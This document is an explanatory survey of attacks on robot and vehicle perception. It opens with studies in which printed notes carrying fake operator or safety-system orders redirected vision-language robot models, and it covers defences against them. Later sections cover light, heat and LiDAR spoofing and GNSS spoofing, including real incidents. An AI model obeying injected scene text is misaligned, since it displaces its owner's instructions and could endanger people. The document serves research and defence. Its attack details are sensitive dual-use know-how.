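Notes that looked like general signage never worked. Notes with fake orders from an operator or a safety system worked 57 to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models were most vulnerable when the owner had spelled out the sorting rules in full, apparently because the note then had a rule to replace.

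The researchers used the models' explanations of their choices to distinguish noticing a note from following it. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the note in 35% of trials, and the model followed it in 77% of those trials, which gives an overall success rate of 27%. Gemini's explanations mentioned the note in 52% of trials, but the model followed it in only 56% of those. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-VL-32B were 24% and 21%.

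| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second query to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text before the model sees the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text is a complete defence only for a robot that never needs to read. Warehouse robots have to read shelf labels and cars temporary road signs. The notes were also plain printed text that software could easily find, and the researchers didn't test notes designed to evade the defences.

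In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) take a less drastic approach. Their software finds text that seems to influence the answer, replaces it with two different irrelevant texts, and checks whether the answers agree. They report a recovery rate of 67.9 to 75.0%, with a harm rate of about 1% or less. They tested it on image sets, not on a robot, where the extra queries would take time.

Attackers can also target a system's response time. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in the scene that makes a model reason for longer instead of changing its decision. The delay is a nuisance in a household robot but may cause a drone to crash during an emergency landing.

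Many vision-language models are vulnerable to misleading text. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which such text lowered the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average. But some robot studies make the attack easier than it would be in practice. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) models a printed notice by adding its text directly to the robot's list of observations, so its success rates are an upper limit for a robot that has to read the notice through a camera. The sign and note studies also used models that are now at least a year old, and the rates for current models could be much higher or lower.

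### Driving as an attack

An attacker can also cause harm without causing any false sensor readings. A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi and brakes creates a real hazard, which every sensor detects correctly. Sun and colleagues cite research in which an attacker's car moves in a plausible way but causes the victim's car to hit a pedestrian or another vehicle. The attacker has to know how the victim's planner tends to react and be there in person, in a vehicle that the victim's cameras record.

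Attackers can also exploit a planner's caution. Wan and colleagues, cited by Sun and colleagues, found that harmless-looking conditions on the road could keep an overcautious planner stationary indefinitely. Protesters in San Francisco exploited this caution in the summer of 2023, when they disabled Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They needed no knowledge of the software, and passers-by could see what they were doing.

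Extra sensors and image filters don't help against these methods, because there is no error to correct. A company can make its planner less cautious or let remote staff overrule it. But a planner that is more willing to drive past an odd object is harder to stop and easier to lead into a collision, so the company has to choose which of the two attacks to make more difficult.

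## Light and heat aimed at cameras and LiDAR

An outsider can make a sensor's measurements wrong by aiming light or heat at it, whereas posters, paint and traffic cones leave the sensor working normally. Sound can also blur a camera's image, and Security Boulevard's *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes how electromagnetic interference can disturb a LiDAR's circuits. Light is the more direct route because cameras and LiDARs are designed to detect it.

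### How stray light becomes a false image

Each pixel in a camera collects light for a set time, called the exposure, and can record only up to a maximum amount. Pixels that exceed the maximum come out white, so a bright lamp pointed at the lens can wipe out part of the image. The lamp can also make shadowed objects in the rest of the image too dark to detect, because cameras shorten the exposure when the image is too bright.

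Most cameras use a rolling shutter, which reads the pixels one row at a time. If a lamp flickers during the readout, some rows record its light and others don't, so the image contains stripes that people in the street can't see. In a hypothetical camera with a very short exposure that reads 1,000 rows in 20 milliseconds, a 2-millisecond flash would brighten about 100 rows. Researchers have used such stripes to hide objects and to imitate traffic-light signals, but an attacker usually has to study the target's camera model beforehand.

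Many cameras also use *high dynamic range* (HDR) imaging. One exposure can't capture both a dark road and a pair of headlights, so the camera takes several in quick succession and merges them. The merged image takes its bright areas from the short exposures and its shadows from the long ones. Some commercial sensors take three exposures, lasting about 0.8, 6 and 50 milliseconds. The merging software relies on the lighting staying the same throughout.

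In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsed light to break the assumption that each exposure receives light in proportion to its length. The assumption holds for a steady lamp, as it does for any other object. But a short exposure may fall between two flashes of a pulsed lamp and receive none of its light, while a long one catches several flashes, which makes the exposures inconsistent. The attacker doesn't need to know how the camera merges them or synchronise the flashes exactly.

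The image often comes out darker, even though the attack adds light. Manufacturers keep their merging software secret, but one likely reason is that the software treats the flash as a very bright part of the scene and darkens everything else to fit it in.

The researchers tested seven cameras indoors, in low light and from 2 metres away, and compared the pulsed light with steady light of the same measured brightness. An iPhone 16 Pro lost at least 80% of its image brightness in half of the frames, and a Wyze home security camera did in a third of them. Several other cameras mainly produced brighter images. One camera with no HDR merging also lost at least half its brightness in 27% of frames, but 80% or more in only 1%. Pulsed light can evidently disturb a camera without HDR merging, and merging seems to matter most for the largest losses of brightness.

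Domeke and colleagues also tried the attack on a parked car with a comma 3X, a dashboard device that runs openpilot, placing the light 3 metres directly in front of the camera. With an object ahead, openpilot displayed a blocked path in red when there was no attack, but no path during the attack. The image area containing a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter and showed glare. They didn't observe what openpilot detected internally, so the test can't show whether a moving car would have stopped, handed control to the driver or carried on. The images also contained a dark horizontal band like those a rolling shutter produces, so merging may not be the only cause.

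The attack is weak in daylight and at a distance. In simulation, it changed the image by less than about 8% in daytime even at the closest range, and at night the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. With the real iPhone, the typical change in brightness fell by about 90% when the researchers raised the ambient light from darkness to 27 lux, roughly the level on a brightly lit street. A car approaching the junction at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres for an emergency stop, so a lamp at the junction that works only within 10 metres would take effect too late to hide the stationary vehicle. The attack would be more of a threat to a slow delivery robot, or if the attacker drove just ahead of the victim.

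The researchers wrote defensive software that compares the exposures before merging them and discards one that doesn't fit. In simulated night scenes, it caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and cut the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. However, they corrupted only the longest exposure, so they tested the defence against just one kind of interference. The unoptimised version added about 109 milliseconds per image, or about three frames for a camera running at 30 frames a second. Sensors that capture bright and dark detail at the same moment avoid the problem altogether.

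### Projectors and infrared light

An attacker can project a false object onto a road or wall without painting it. In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues made a Tesla slow down by projecting a picture of a pedestrian onto a road. They also made a Tesla stop by showing a stop sign for half a second within a billboard advertisement. Nguyen and colleagues similarly changed the steering of small research vehicles by projecting lane lines.

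Projectors only add light, so they depend on the surroundings being dark. A projector that adds 1,500 lux to a surface makes it only 1.5% brighter in direct sunlight, which provides about 100,000 lux. On a street lit at 15 lux, the same picture is a hundred times as bright as its surroundings. Anyone nearby can see it too, although a pedestrian or driver may not notice a picture that lasts half a second.

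Attackers can also use infrared light, which people can't see. The silicon in a camera sensor responds to wavelengths slightly too long for the human eye, and manufacturers normally fit a filter to block them. Some vehicle cameras lack the filter because infrared helps them at night. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) describes an attack that shines an infrared laser on a traffic sign. A camera without a filter records a bright patch on the sign, while a driver sees nothing unusual. The perception model then misclassifies the sign, much as it would if the sign had a sticker on it. A filter stops this attack but somewhat reduces the camera's night vision.

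### Heat lamps and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the much longer infrared waves that warm objects give off. They can detect a pedestrian in complete darkness or fog, and companies such as Zoox and Nuro have added them to their vehicles. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to mislead thermal cameras with an ordinary heat lamp. The lamp's radiation is invisible, and people more than about a metre away don't feel the warmth.

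A thermal sensor measures thousands of levels of heat, which the camera has to squeeze into the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image. The simplest way is a linear scale:

P = 255 × (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

where I is the reading at one pixel, P is its brightness in the image, and I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest readings in the scene. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the readings run from 0 to 4,000 and a pedestrian's is 3,000. The pedestrian's brightness is then 191. If a hot lamp raises the maximum to 16,000, it falls to 48, although the pedestrian is as warm as before.

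Manufacturers know about this problem and use methods that give more contrast to the crowded parts of the scale. However, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that one widely used method behaves like the linear one when a scene contains a wide range of temperatures. With one typical setting, this would happen in 19 to 61% of the images in three public datasets. In their measurements, a pedestrian's brightness fell by 91% when the lamp was 2 metres from the camera and by 50% at 20 metres. The pedestrian's position made no difference, so the attacker can put the lamp anywhere in the camera's view.

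The researchers then added the effect to recorded driving images and ran three detectors on them. The detectors' accuracy for pedestrians, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below 0.1. Two of them were already poor at this task, scoring 0.30 and 0.35 without the attack, while the third had scored 0.73.

The lamp can also create false objects. Thermal sensors drift as they warm up, so the camera recalibrates every few minutes. If something hot stays in view during recalibration, the camera treats part of its heat as sensor error and subtracts it from later images. Once the object is gone, the subtraction leaves a mark in its shape until the next calibration. A lamp behind a human-shaped cut-out can leave a mark that a detector reports as a pedestrian minutes after the car has driven away. The attack requires a long exposure, as might happen at a red light, and the laboratory measurements used a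 lamp only 50 centimetres from the camera.

The other way to create a false object uses reflections inside the lens. A bright source produces a faint second image on the opposite side of the picture. In ordinary cameras, this image tends to be a polygon, the shape of the aperture, but the round apertures and special lenses of thermal cameras preserve the shape of the source.

In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the attack made detectors miss real pedestrians up to 100% of the time and created false obstacles with up to 91% success. The attacker had to know how the camera processes images but needed no access to the car's software. An attacker can learn about the processing from manuals and a purchased camera. The researchers' countermeasures reduced the accuracy loss caused by the contrast attack from 50% to 4% and removed all the false objects in their outdoor tests.

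Combining thermal and ordinary cameras helps less than one might expect. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 45% in the two combined models tested. It explains that a system may rely most on its thermal camera when the ordinary camera captures only darkness, which lets a false heat source dominate the result. LiDAR is a better check because it works in the dark and a heat lamp doesn't affect its timing.

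### False echoes and flooding

A LiDAR converts the time an echo takes to return into a distance:

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second, and t is the time. Dividing by two accounts for the journey out and back. An echo from an object 10 metres away returns after 2 × 10 / 300,000,000 seconds, or about 67 nanoseconds. An error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres.

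A LiDAR sensor has no inherent way to distinguish its own returning light from an attacker's. If an attacker's pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires and is stronger than the real echo, the LiDAR records a point 10 metres away in the direction it was scanning. The attacker can fairly easily produce a stronger pulse because their laser points straight at the sensor, while a real surface scatters light in all directions and returns only a tiny part of it. By repeating this for many directions, the attacker can form a false wall or vehicle out of these points, which is called an appearing attack.

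An attacker who waits for a LiDAR pulse before replying cannot make a false point appear closer to the car than they are. If they stand 20 metres away, the pulse takes 67 nanoseconds to reach them and the reply takes another 67, so the false point appears at least 20 metres away. To place it closer, they have to predict when the LiDAR will fire next and send their pulse before the LiDAR's arrives.

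Attackers can use the same control to hide an object, by moving its points far away or so close that the LiDAR discards them as too near. A cruder method, which requires no prediction, is to flood the sensor with rapid pulses. In each interval when the LiDAR can detect an echo, it receives one of the attacker's pulses and records a random distance. A cloud of scattered points then replaces the real object's points. This is jamming, but it is also a hiding attack if the detector finds no object in the cloud.

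### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

In 2015, Jonathan Petit and colleagues replayed a LiDAR's pulses to it from 1 metre away. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) also targeted the perception software that processes the sensor's data, aiming to make a false obstacle appear close to the front of a car. For several years, researchers mostly attacked a stationary LiDAR indoors, often the same Velodyne model, from no more than about 5 metres. That model fires in a fixed pattern, so an attacker who has studied one unit can predict how another will fire.

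Newer LiDARs often vary their firing times at random, mainly so that LiDARs on different cars don't interfere with each other. If the firing time varies by 100 nanoseconds, a false point can land up to 15 metres from where the attacker wanted it, so the points meant to form a fake car scatter instead.

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, a 2024 study by Takami Sato and colleagues, tested nine LiDAR models, including several of these newer ones. It showed that attacks that worked on the older Velodyne do not necessarily work on other models. Random timing blocked attacks that rely on predicting it, but did not stop flooding, which removed almost all the points across a sector of about 80 degrees. The tests covered distances of up to 10 metres.

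One feature, *pulse fingerprinting*, did resist flooding, which succeeded only 2.1% of the time in 2024 against LiDARs that use it. These LiDARs appear to send two pulses for each measurement, with a gap between them that changes every time, and they reject any echo with a different gap.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues got around that protection about a year later, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). They reasoned that if the false pulses are close enough together, some pair of them will match the right gap by chance. Sending pulses that fast normally overheats the laser and makes it too weak, so they used the LiDAR's own light to work out roughly where it was scanning and attacked only while it faced the object they wanted to hide. They call this grey-box because it requires some knowledge of the scan but not an exact prediction.

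In an indoor test on two Hesai LiDAR models that use fingerprinting, ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points. Within a sector 20 degrees wide, the new version removed 100% on one model and 96% on the other, which is enough to hide a person or a car at most distances. With a 60-degree sector, it removed only 90% and 38%, so fingerprinting still limits how much of the scene an attacker can erase. A third model, from Livox, had a check so loose that ordinary flooding was enough.

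A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match, but it needs more pulses. Regulations limit a LiDAR's laser power to protect people's eyes, so each pulse would have to be weaker, which would shorten the LiDAR's range. Fingerprinting also can't help when the false echo comes from the LiDAR's own light, because that echo carries the correct fingerprint. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors misled a LiDAR and disrupted Autoware's object detection without any transmitter.

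### Tests on a moving car

Before 2025, the fastest LiDAR anyone had attacked was moving at about 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues built a spoofer that tracks an approaching car and could aim at one travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. They tested it on a straight, flat private road, with the spoofer 2 metres from the lane and a pedestrian beside the lane, 10 metres from the spoofer. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards them four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h.

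The table shows the results at 60 km/h. The researchers attacked the Livox Horizon, a newer LiDAR, with ordinary flooding. They used the new version on the Hesai AT128 because it has pulse fingerprinting.

| Distance from car to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: pedestrian detected without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: pedestrian detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
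| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

The Horizon results are strong evidence. A car at 60 km/h takes three seconds to go from 70 metres away to 20, which is the braking distance the researchers give for that speed, excluding reaction time. The pedestrian stayed hidden for nearly all of those three seconds. The attack was no less successful at higher speeds, so the tracking evidently kept up.

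The AT128 results are less convincing close to the car. The researchers attribute the drop in success to their receiver sometimes missing the LiDAR's light. But between 20 and 30 metres, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack, so a 50% success rate there is hard to distinguish from the detector's ordinary misses.

In these runs the car didn't drive itself, and the detectors used LiDAR alone. The researchers therefore also tested a small self-driving vehicle controlled by an older version of Autoware. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock-up of an SUV. When they flooded its LiDAR, it drove into the mock-up at about 5 km/h. In another run, at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. These tests took place at night, and the vehicle's Velodyne LiDAR had a predictable firing pattern.

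Together, the two sets of tests cover most of what an attack on a real car would involve, but no single test covered all of it. The car tested at high speed wasn't driving itself, and the self-driving vehicle was slow and had an older LiDAR. A robotaxi would also have cameras and radar, which a laser aimed at the LiDAR would not affect. Sato and colleagues argue that highly automated cars depend so heavily on LiDAR that other sensors are far from a sufficient defence. Their experiment doesn't show whether this is true, because the vehicle that crashed was using LiDAR to detect objects.

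Flooding produces scattered points that look unlike any real scene, and the researchers expect that software could recognise them fairly easily. The car could then slow down. Similarly, Tesla's cars already warn the driver when all three front cameras stop working properly. The researchers informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight self-driving companies before publishing, so some may have added defences since.

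### Moving a car on its own map

Localisation software also relies on LiDAR, shifting the car's estimated position until each new scan lines up with a map or earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) studied how much an attacker could disturb this process from the roadside.

The software is hard to fool with random interference because it uses thousands of points and expects some to be missing. However, the points are not equally useful. Points on a wall alongside the road show how far left or right the car is, but are little help in working out how far along the road it is. For that, the software needs points on surfaces that face the car, such as the end of a building.

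At each step, the software calculates a correction to its position:

δ = H⁻¹b, with H = Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ

Here b measures how badly the scan and the map disagree, and Jᵢ describes how the mismatch at point i changes as the estimated position moves. Each point adds to H only in the directions in which it helps locate the car. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 400 points lie on walls beside the road and 20 on a surface facing the car. In a simplified version with two directions, H has an entry of 400 for the sideways position and 20 for the forward position. If an attacker removes the 20 points, less than 5% of the total, the forward entry becomes zero, H has no inverse, and the software has no basis for judging how far along the road the car is.

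Nagata and colleagues used this idea to score how vulnerable each place on a route is. Open areas tend to be more vulnerable than streets lined with buildings, because their useful points are often bunched together where one laser can reach them. In simulation, a spoofer that used flooding caused an average error of 14 metres from a well-chosen place, compared with about 1 metre from a random place. Operators can use the score to find vulnerable places on their own routes.

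In a real test with a ground vehicle, flooding caused position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres in three widely used localisation programs, and false points caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. On a local road, a car needs to move only about 0.3 metres sideways to touch the lane line. In the simulation, false points had done more damage than flooding, but the real equipment could reproduce only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 scan lines.

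These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The vehicle followed a known route and used no IMU or GNSS, and the researchers limited its LiDAR to a range of 50 metres, which removed distant landmarks that might have stabilised the position estimate. Autoware's default localisation also uses an IMU, which would help to expose a sudden jump of 4 metres. The attack is therefore most relevant to simple robots and shuttles that navigate by LiDAR alone.

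### Aim, distance and sunlight

Attacks with lamps, lasers and projectors all need a clear line of sight to the sensor or to the surface it is sensing. Aiming at a moving sensor is particularly hard. At 100 metres, an error of one degree moves the beam by about 1.7 metres, enough to miss a LiDAR. The 2025 spoofer turned only from side to side, so the researchers had to set it to the height of the target's LiDAR beforehand and use a flat road. A hill or a passing lorry would interrupt the attack.

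The LiDAR constantly emits laser light that reveals its position, which makes the attacker's task easier. In the researchers' tests, a detector using an ordinary camera couldn't find a LiDAR from 10 metres away, whereas one using an infrared camera found it at least 90% of the time at up to 20 metres. The simplest form of infrared tracking followed the brightest spot in the image, so sunlight sometimes misled it, and it once locked on to a reflection from a street light. A trained detector solved most of these problems.

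Daylight is a much greater obstacle to attacks on cameras than to attacks on LiDAR. Light from a projector or flashing lamp has to be visible against sunlight, while a LiDAR spoofer's signal only has to be stronger than the faint echo of the LiDAR's own pulse, which the sensor can already detect in daylight. Both kinds of attack also depend on distance. When researchers injected a false wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h, the LiDAR recorded about 1,000 false points with the wall 20 to 30 metres away, but only about 250 at 50 to 60 metres.

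Having several LiDARs doesn't necessarily protect a car. Sato and colleagues point out that manufacturers avoid pointing two at the same area because they interfere with each other, so an attacker may need to disturb only one. The spoofer cost about $2,300, plus roughly $10,000 of laboratory equipment, and took considerable engineering skill to build. It would have to stand beside the road, where the car's cameras could record it even though people can't see its laser.

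### Tape on the sensor window

An attacker who can briefly touch the car doesn't have to aim at it while it is moving. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes *Perspective-Shift Attacks*, which researchers from Munich presented at USENIX VehicleSec in August 2026. The attacker sticks a particular kind of tape over a LiDAR or camera, which doesn't require breaking in because the sensors are on the outside of the car.

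The name suggests that the tape changes the direction from which light seems to arrive. A bend of one degree would make an object 50 metres away appear almost 90 centimetres from its true position, enough to place a parked car partly in the wrong lane. A LiDAR would still measure nearly the correct distance, and the returning pulses would still carry the right fingerprint because the LiDAR emitted them. Laskov gives no success rates, so it is unclear how large a shift the tape can produce or how long a car would drive before its software detected the shift.

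Tape over a sensor stays in place on every road and in any weather until someone removes it, whereas a laser works only where the attacker has set it up. But the tape can't respond to what the car is doing, and it leaves physical evidence. A car with several sensors could detect that data from the covered one constantly conflicts with data from the rest. Robotaxi companies can also check the sensor windows whenever a car returns to its depot, while private owners may go for weeks without looking.

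## False satellite-positioning and radar signals

Satellite-positioning (GNSS) receivers and radars both measure distance by timing radio signals, and both can accept an imitation that arrives at the wrong moment. Because radio waves spread out as they travel, an attacker who uses them can usually aim less carefully than one who uses a laser, which has to hit a sensor window a few centimetres wide, often on a moving car. Radio waves also pass through rain and fog. Armed forces already disrupt satellite positioning for thousands of aircraft and ships, but the evidence on false radar signals comes mainly from experiments.

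### From arrival times to a position

Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time at which it sends its signal. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. But the receiver's clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance. Engineers call the result a *pseudorange*:

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where ρᵢ is the pseudorange to satellite i, x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. The position has three coordinates, so with the clock error there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites.

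A small timing error makes a large difference. If a false signal arrives 100 nanoseconds later than the real one would have, it adds

300,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 30 metres

to that satellite's pseudorange. If every signal arrives 100 nanoseconds late, though, the position doesn't change at all, because the receiver attributes the delay to its own clock.

To move the position, the attacker has to change the signals by different amounts. For example, making a receiver appear 30 metres east of its true position requires shortening the pseudorange to a satellite due east and 30 degrees above the horizon by 26 metres, lengthening the pseudorange to a satellite due west at the same elevation by 26 metres, and leaving the pseudorange to a satellite directly overhead unchanged. These changes have the same form, a = Hc, as the consistent false readings in the power-grid example. Many receivers use more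 than four satellites and check whether the pseudoranges agree, which can expose one false satellite but not a complete set of false satellites that agree with each other.

### Why receivers accept imitations

GNSS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals reach the ground with a power of about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, which is weaker than the receiver's own electrical noise. The receiver can still find the signal because each satellite repeats a known code, which the receiver compares with its own copy. The civilian codes are public so that anyone can build a receiver, which also lets anyone generate the same codes.

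An attacker also benefits from being closer to the receiver than a satellite is. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 1 kilometre away needs only about one 400-millionth of a satellite's power to produce an equally strong signal at the receiver, assuming similar antennas.

Jamming exploits this weakness with noise. The receiver loses the satellite signals and reports no position, which the machine can usually detect at once.

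In a gradual takeover, the attacker first matches the timing of the false signals to the real ones, so the receiver detects nothing unusual. The attacker then makes the false signals slightly stronger and, once the receiver starts to follow them, slowly shifts their timing. To line up the signals, the attacker has to know fairly precisely where the victim's antenna is. A cruder method is to jam the receiver first so that it finds the false signals when it searches for satellites again, but the interruption may reveal the attack. In an earlier survey of 71 papers, Xu, Han and colleagues note that an attacker who has captured the receiver can change either the apparent arrival times or the satellite positions in the message.

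A replay attacker picks up real satellite signals with an antenna and retransmits them, immediately or later. Retransmission delays all the signals equally, so the receiver treats the extra delay as a clock error and reports the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own. With this simple form of replay, the attacker can only choose a position by putting an antenna there.

In 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin showed that a takeover can work on a flying drone by sending false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone hovering at a missile range in New Mexico. The drone falsely registered a climb and descended to correct it until a safety pilot intervened. The following year, with the owner's permission, the group turned an $80 million yacht off course with false signals sent from on board. Iran claimed to have used false GPS signals to capture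 an American RQ-170 drone in 2011, but nobody has confirmed that account.

### Interference with aircraft

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, collects data from aircraft recorders as well as reports from airlines. Its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the recorders logged 28.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures don't depend on pilots noticing the problem, but they count lost signals, so they could miss spoofing in which the receiver keeps reporting a false position. IATA is still developing a separate measure for such spoofing.

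IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) counts 25,756 airline reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing from January 2023 to September 2024. Another 8,896 reports involved the ground-proximity warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. A false position can trigger a needless warning to pull up or prevent a necessary one.

Reported jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025 and reported spoofing by 193%, according to IATA (2026). The recorded rate of signal loss rose by only 43% over the same period. Pilots may have become better at recognising interference, or the recorders may be missing much of the spoofing. Interference has clearly grown, but the 193% may overstate the growth in spoofing.

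Some of the worst interference in Europe has been around the Baltic. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* describes a report by Sweden and five neighbouring countries, which found that interference affected nearly 123,000 flights by 365 airlines from January to April 2025. In April, it affected more than 27% of the region's flights. Polskie Radio reports that Sweden's transport agency received 55 reports of interference in 2023, 495 in 2024 and 733 in the first eight months of 2025.

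This interference has caused few known accidents. The Middle East is among the most affected regions, yet IATA counts only one accident in 2025 among airlines from the Middle East and North Africa, in which an aircraft left the runway, and no deaths on board since 2019. Airliners can fall back on trained pilots, air traffic controllers, expensive inertial systems and radio beacons on the ground. A delivery drone may have none of these, so the airline record is better evidence that backups work than that false signals are harmless.

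### Interference with ships

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, brought heavy interference to the shipping lanes around the Strait of Hormuz. The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List counted 3,719 incidents in the first eight days, affecting 2,694 vessels. On 10 March, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a naval advisory body, reported more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours. JMIC (2026) advised crews to check their GPS position against radar and visual bearings.

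Insurance Journal's *Ship Clusters and Speeding Tankers Point to Hormuz Jamming* (2026) describes tracking data that showed at least a dozen clusters of ships near the Strait of Hormuz, some with more than 200 vessels, and some ships apparently travelling at over 100 knots. Despite the article's title, broadcast false signals explain the clusters better than jamming alone, since a jammed receiver should report no position. Every receiver in range of the broadcast picks up the same false signals, treats its distance from the transmitter as a clock error, and reports the same false position. Some ships transmit false positions to hide their movements, so tracking data can't prove that false signals affected a ship's receiver.

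The interference has risen and fallen with the conflict. By 12 April, JMIC (2026) described it as sporadic and localised. In August, UKMTO, the British navy's shipping advisory service, reported that it was below its March peak and that physical attacks were the greater concern (*Voluntary Reporting Area Overview*, 2026). But in November, Harding (2026) reported in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and that companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

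GPS interference also occurs outside war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident involving seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach on the night of 29 January 2026.

### Targets and bystanders

Most of these aircraft and ships were probably not the intended targets. IATA names armed forces as the biggest source of deliberate interference that harms civil aviation. An army that jams GPS to stop incoming drones transmits deliberately, but it may not intend to affect the airliners overhead.

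Intent is often hard to establish even when the source is known. Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency says six Baltic-region countries traced interference to Russia, and that Russia didn't reply when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, told it to stop. ICAO (2025) then condemned both Russia and North Korea. Humphreys, in *Interference in European Skies* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2025), links much of Russia's activity directly to the war in Ukraine, but considers interference originating far from the front, such as in Kaliningrad, more likely to be offensive.

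Attacks aimed at a particular vessel are harder to document. Analysts at Lloyd's List Intelligence concluded that false signals had probably drawn the British tanker *Stena Impero* into Iranian waters before Iran seized it in 2019. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025. Several independent analyses attributed the grounding to spoofing, but the shipping company hasn't confirmed it, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Even if the analyses are right, the ship could have sailed into signals meant for another target.

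Interference near an accident doesn't prove that the two are connected. Two tankers, *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, collided near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2025, a day after an official warning about interference. Lloyd's List reported that *Front Eagle*'s tracking signal had been disturbed more than 24 hours before the collision. The ship's owner called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict.

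Recorded incidents are strong evidence that states can deny or falsify satellite positions over large areas for months, but weaker evidence about whether an attacker could shift one robotaxi's computed position by a few metres. A broadcast that gives hundreds of ships the same false position makes most of their positions jump a long way, which a simple check would catch. A believable shift requires signals matched to one victim's position and movement.

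### Drones and road vehicles

Drones have been affected too, but the evidence is much more limited. Baltic News' *International Civil Aviation Organization tells Russia to stop GNSS interference* says that interference in the Baltic region has made drones uncontrollable, but does not say how many. In 2018, 46 drones fell during a light show in Hong Kong, and the organisers blamed GPS jamming. Many military drones in Ukraine now navigate partly by camera or receive commands through an optical fibre, in part because both sides jam radio signals heavily.

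Most documented effects of false positioning signals on the road involve navigation apps. In 2024, phones in northern Israel often showed their owners at Beirut airport, which confused drivers and taxi services. Zeng and colleagues tested deliberate misdirection in 2018, choosing false positions so that the app's turn-by-turn directions still matched the real roads. In a driving simulator, 38 of 40 people followed the directions to the wrong destination.

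The best-known test on an automated car came from Regulus Cyber, a company that sells protection against spoofing. In 2019, it sent false GPS signals to a Tesla Model 3 following a route on a motorway. The car slowed down and turned off well before its real exit. The testers had put the transmitting antenna on the car's roof, so they didn't show that the attack would work from another vehicle.

Xu and colleagues point to a less obvious risk, that a false position can make some driving software check the wrong traffic light even though the camera is working. The software uses the car's position to decide which part of the camera image should contain the relevant light. Similarly, a car that finds the stop line from its map will stop 12 metres past the line if its estimated position is 12 metres behind its true one.

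A false GNSS position affects a vehicle's driving only if it gets into the final position estimate. A robotaxi also estimates its position by matching LiDAR scans against a map. Sensor fusion may reject the false GNSS position or follow it, depending on how uncertain the estimates from the other sensors are. The 2020 FusionRipper attack exploits moments when that uncertainty is high.

### What authentication can and can't prove

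Galileo, the European system, introduced a free defence against forged messages in July 2025. Its *Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (OSNMA) adds a tag to the navigation message, much like the tags that protect CAN messages. But a satellite can't share a secret key with millions of receivers, since an attacker could extract it from any one of them. Galileo solves this by publishing each key after receivers have stored the message and its tag:

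t = MAC(Kᵢ, m), with Kᵢ₋₁ = h(Kᵢ)

Here t is the tag, m is the message, and Kᵢ is the key that the satellite reveals later. The function h is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A receiver that trusts an earlier key can therefore verify the new one by applying h to it, but nobody can work out the next key in advance. Receivers reject new messages tagged with a key that is already public, so an attacker cannot use a revealed key to forge them.

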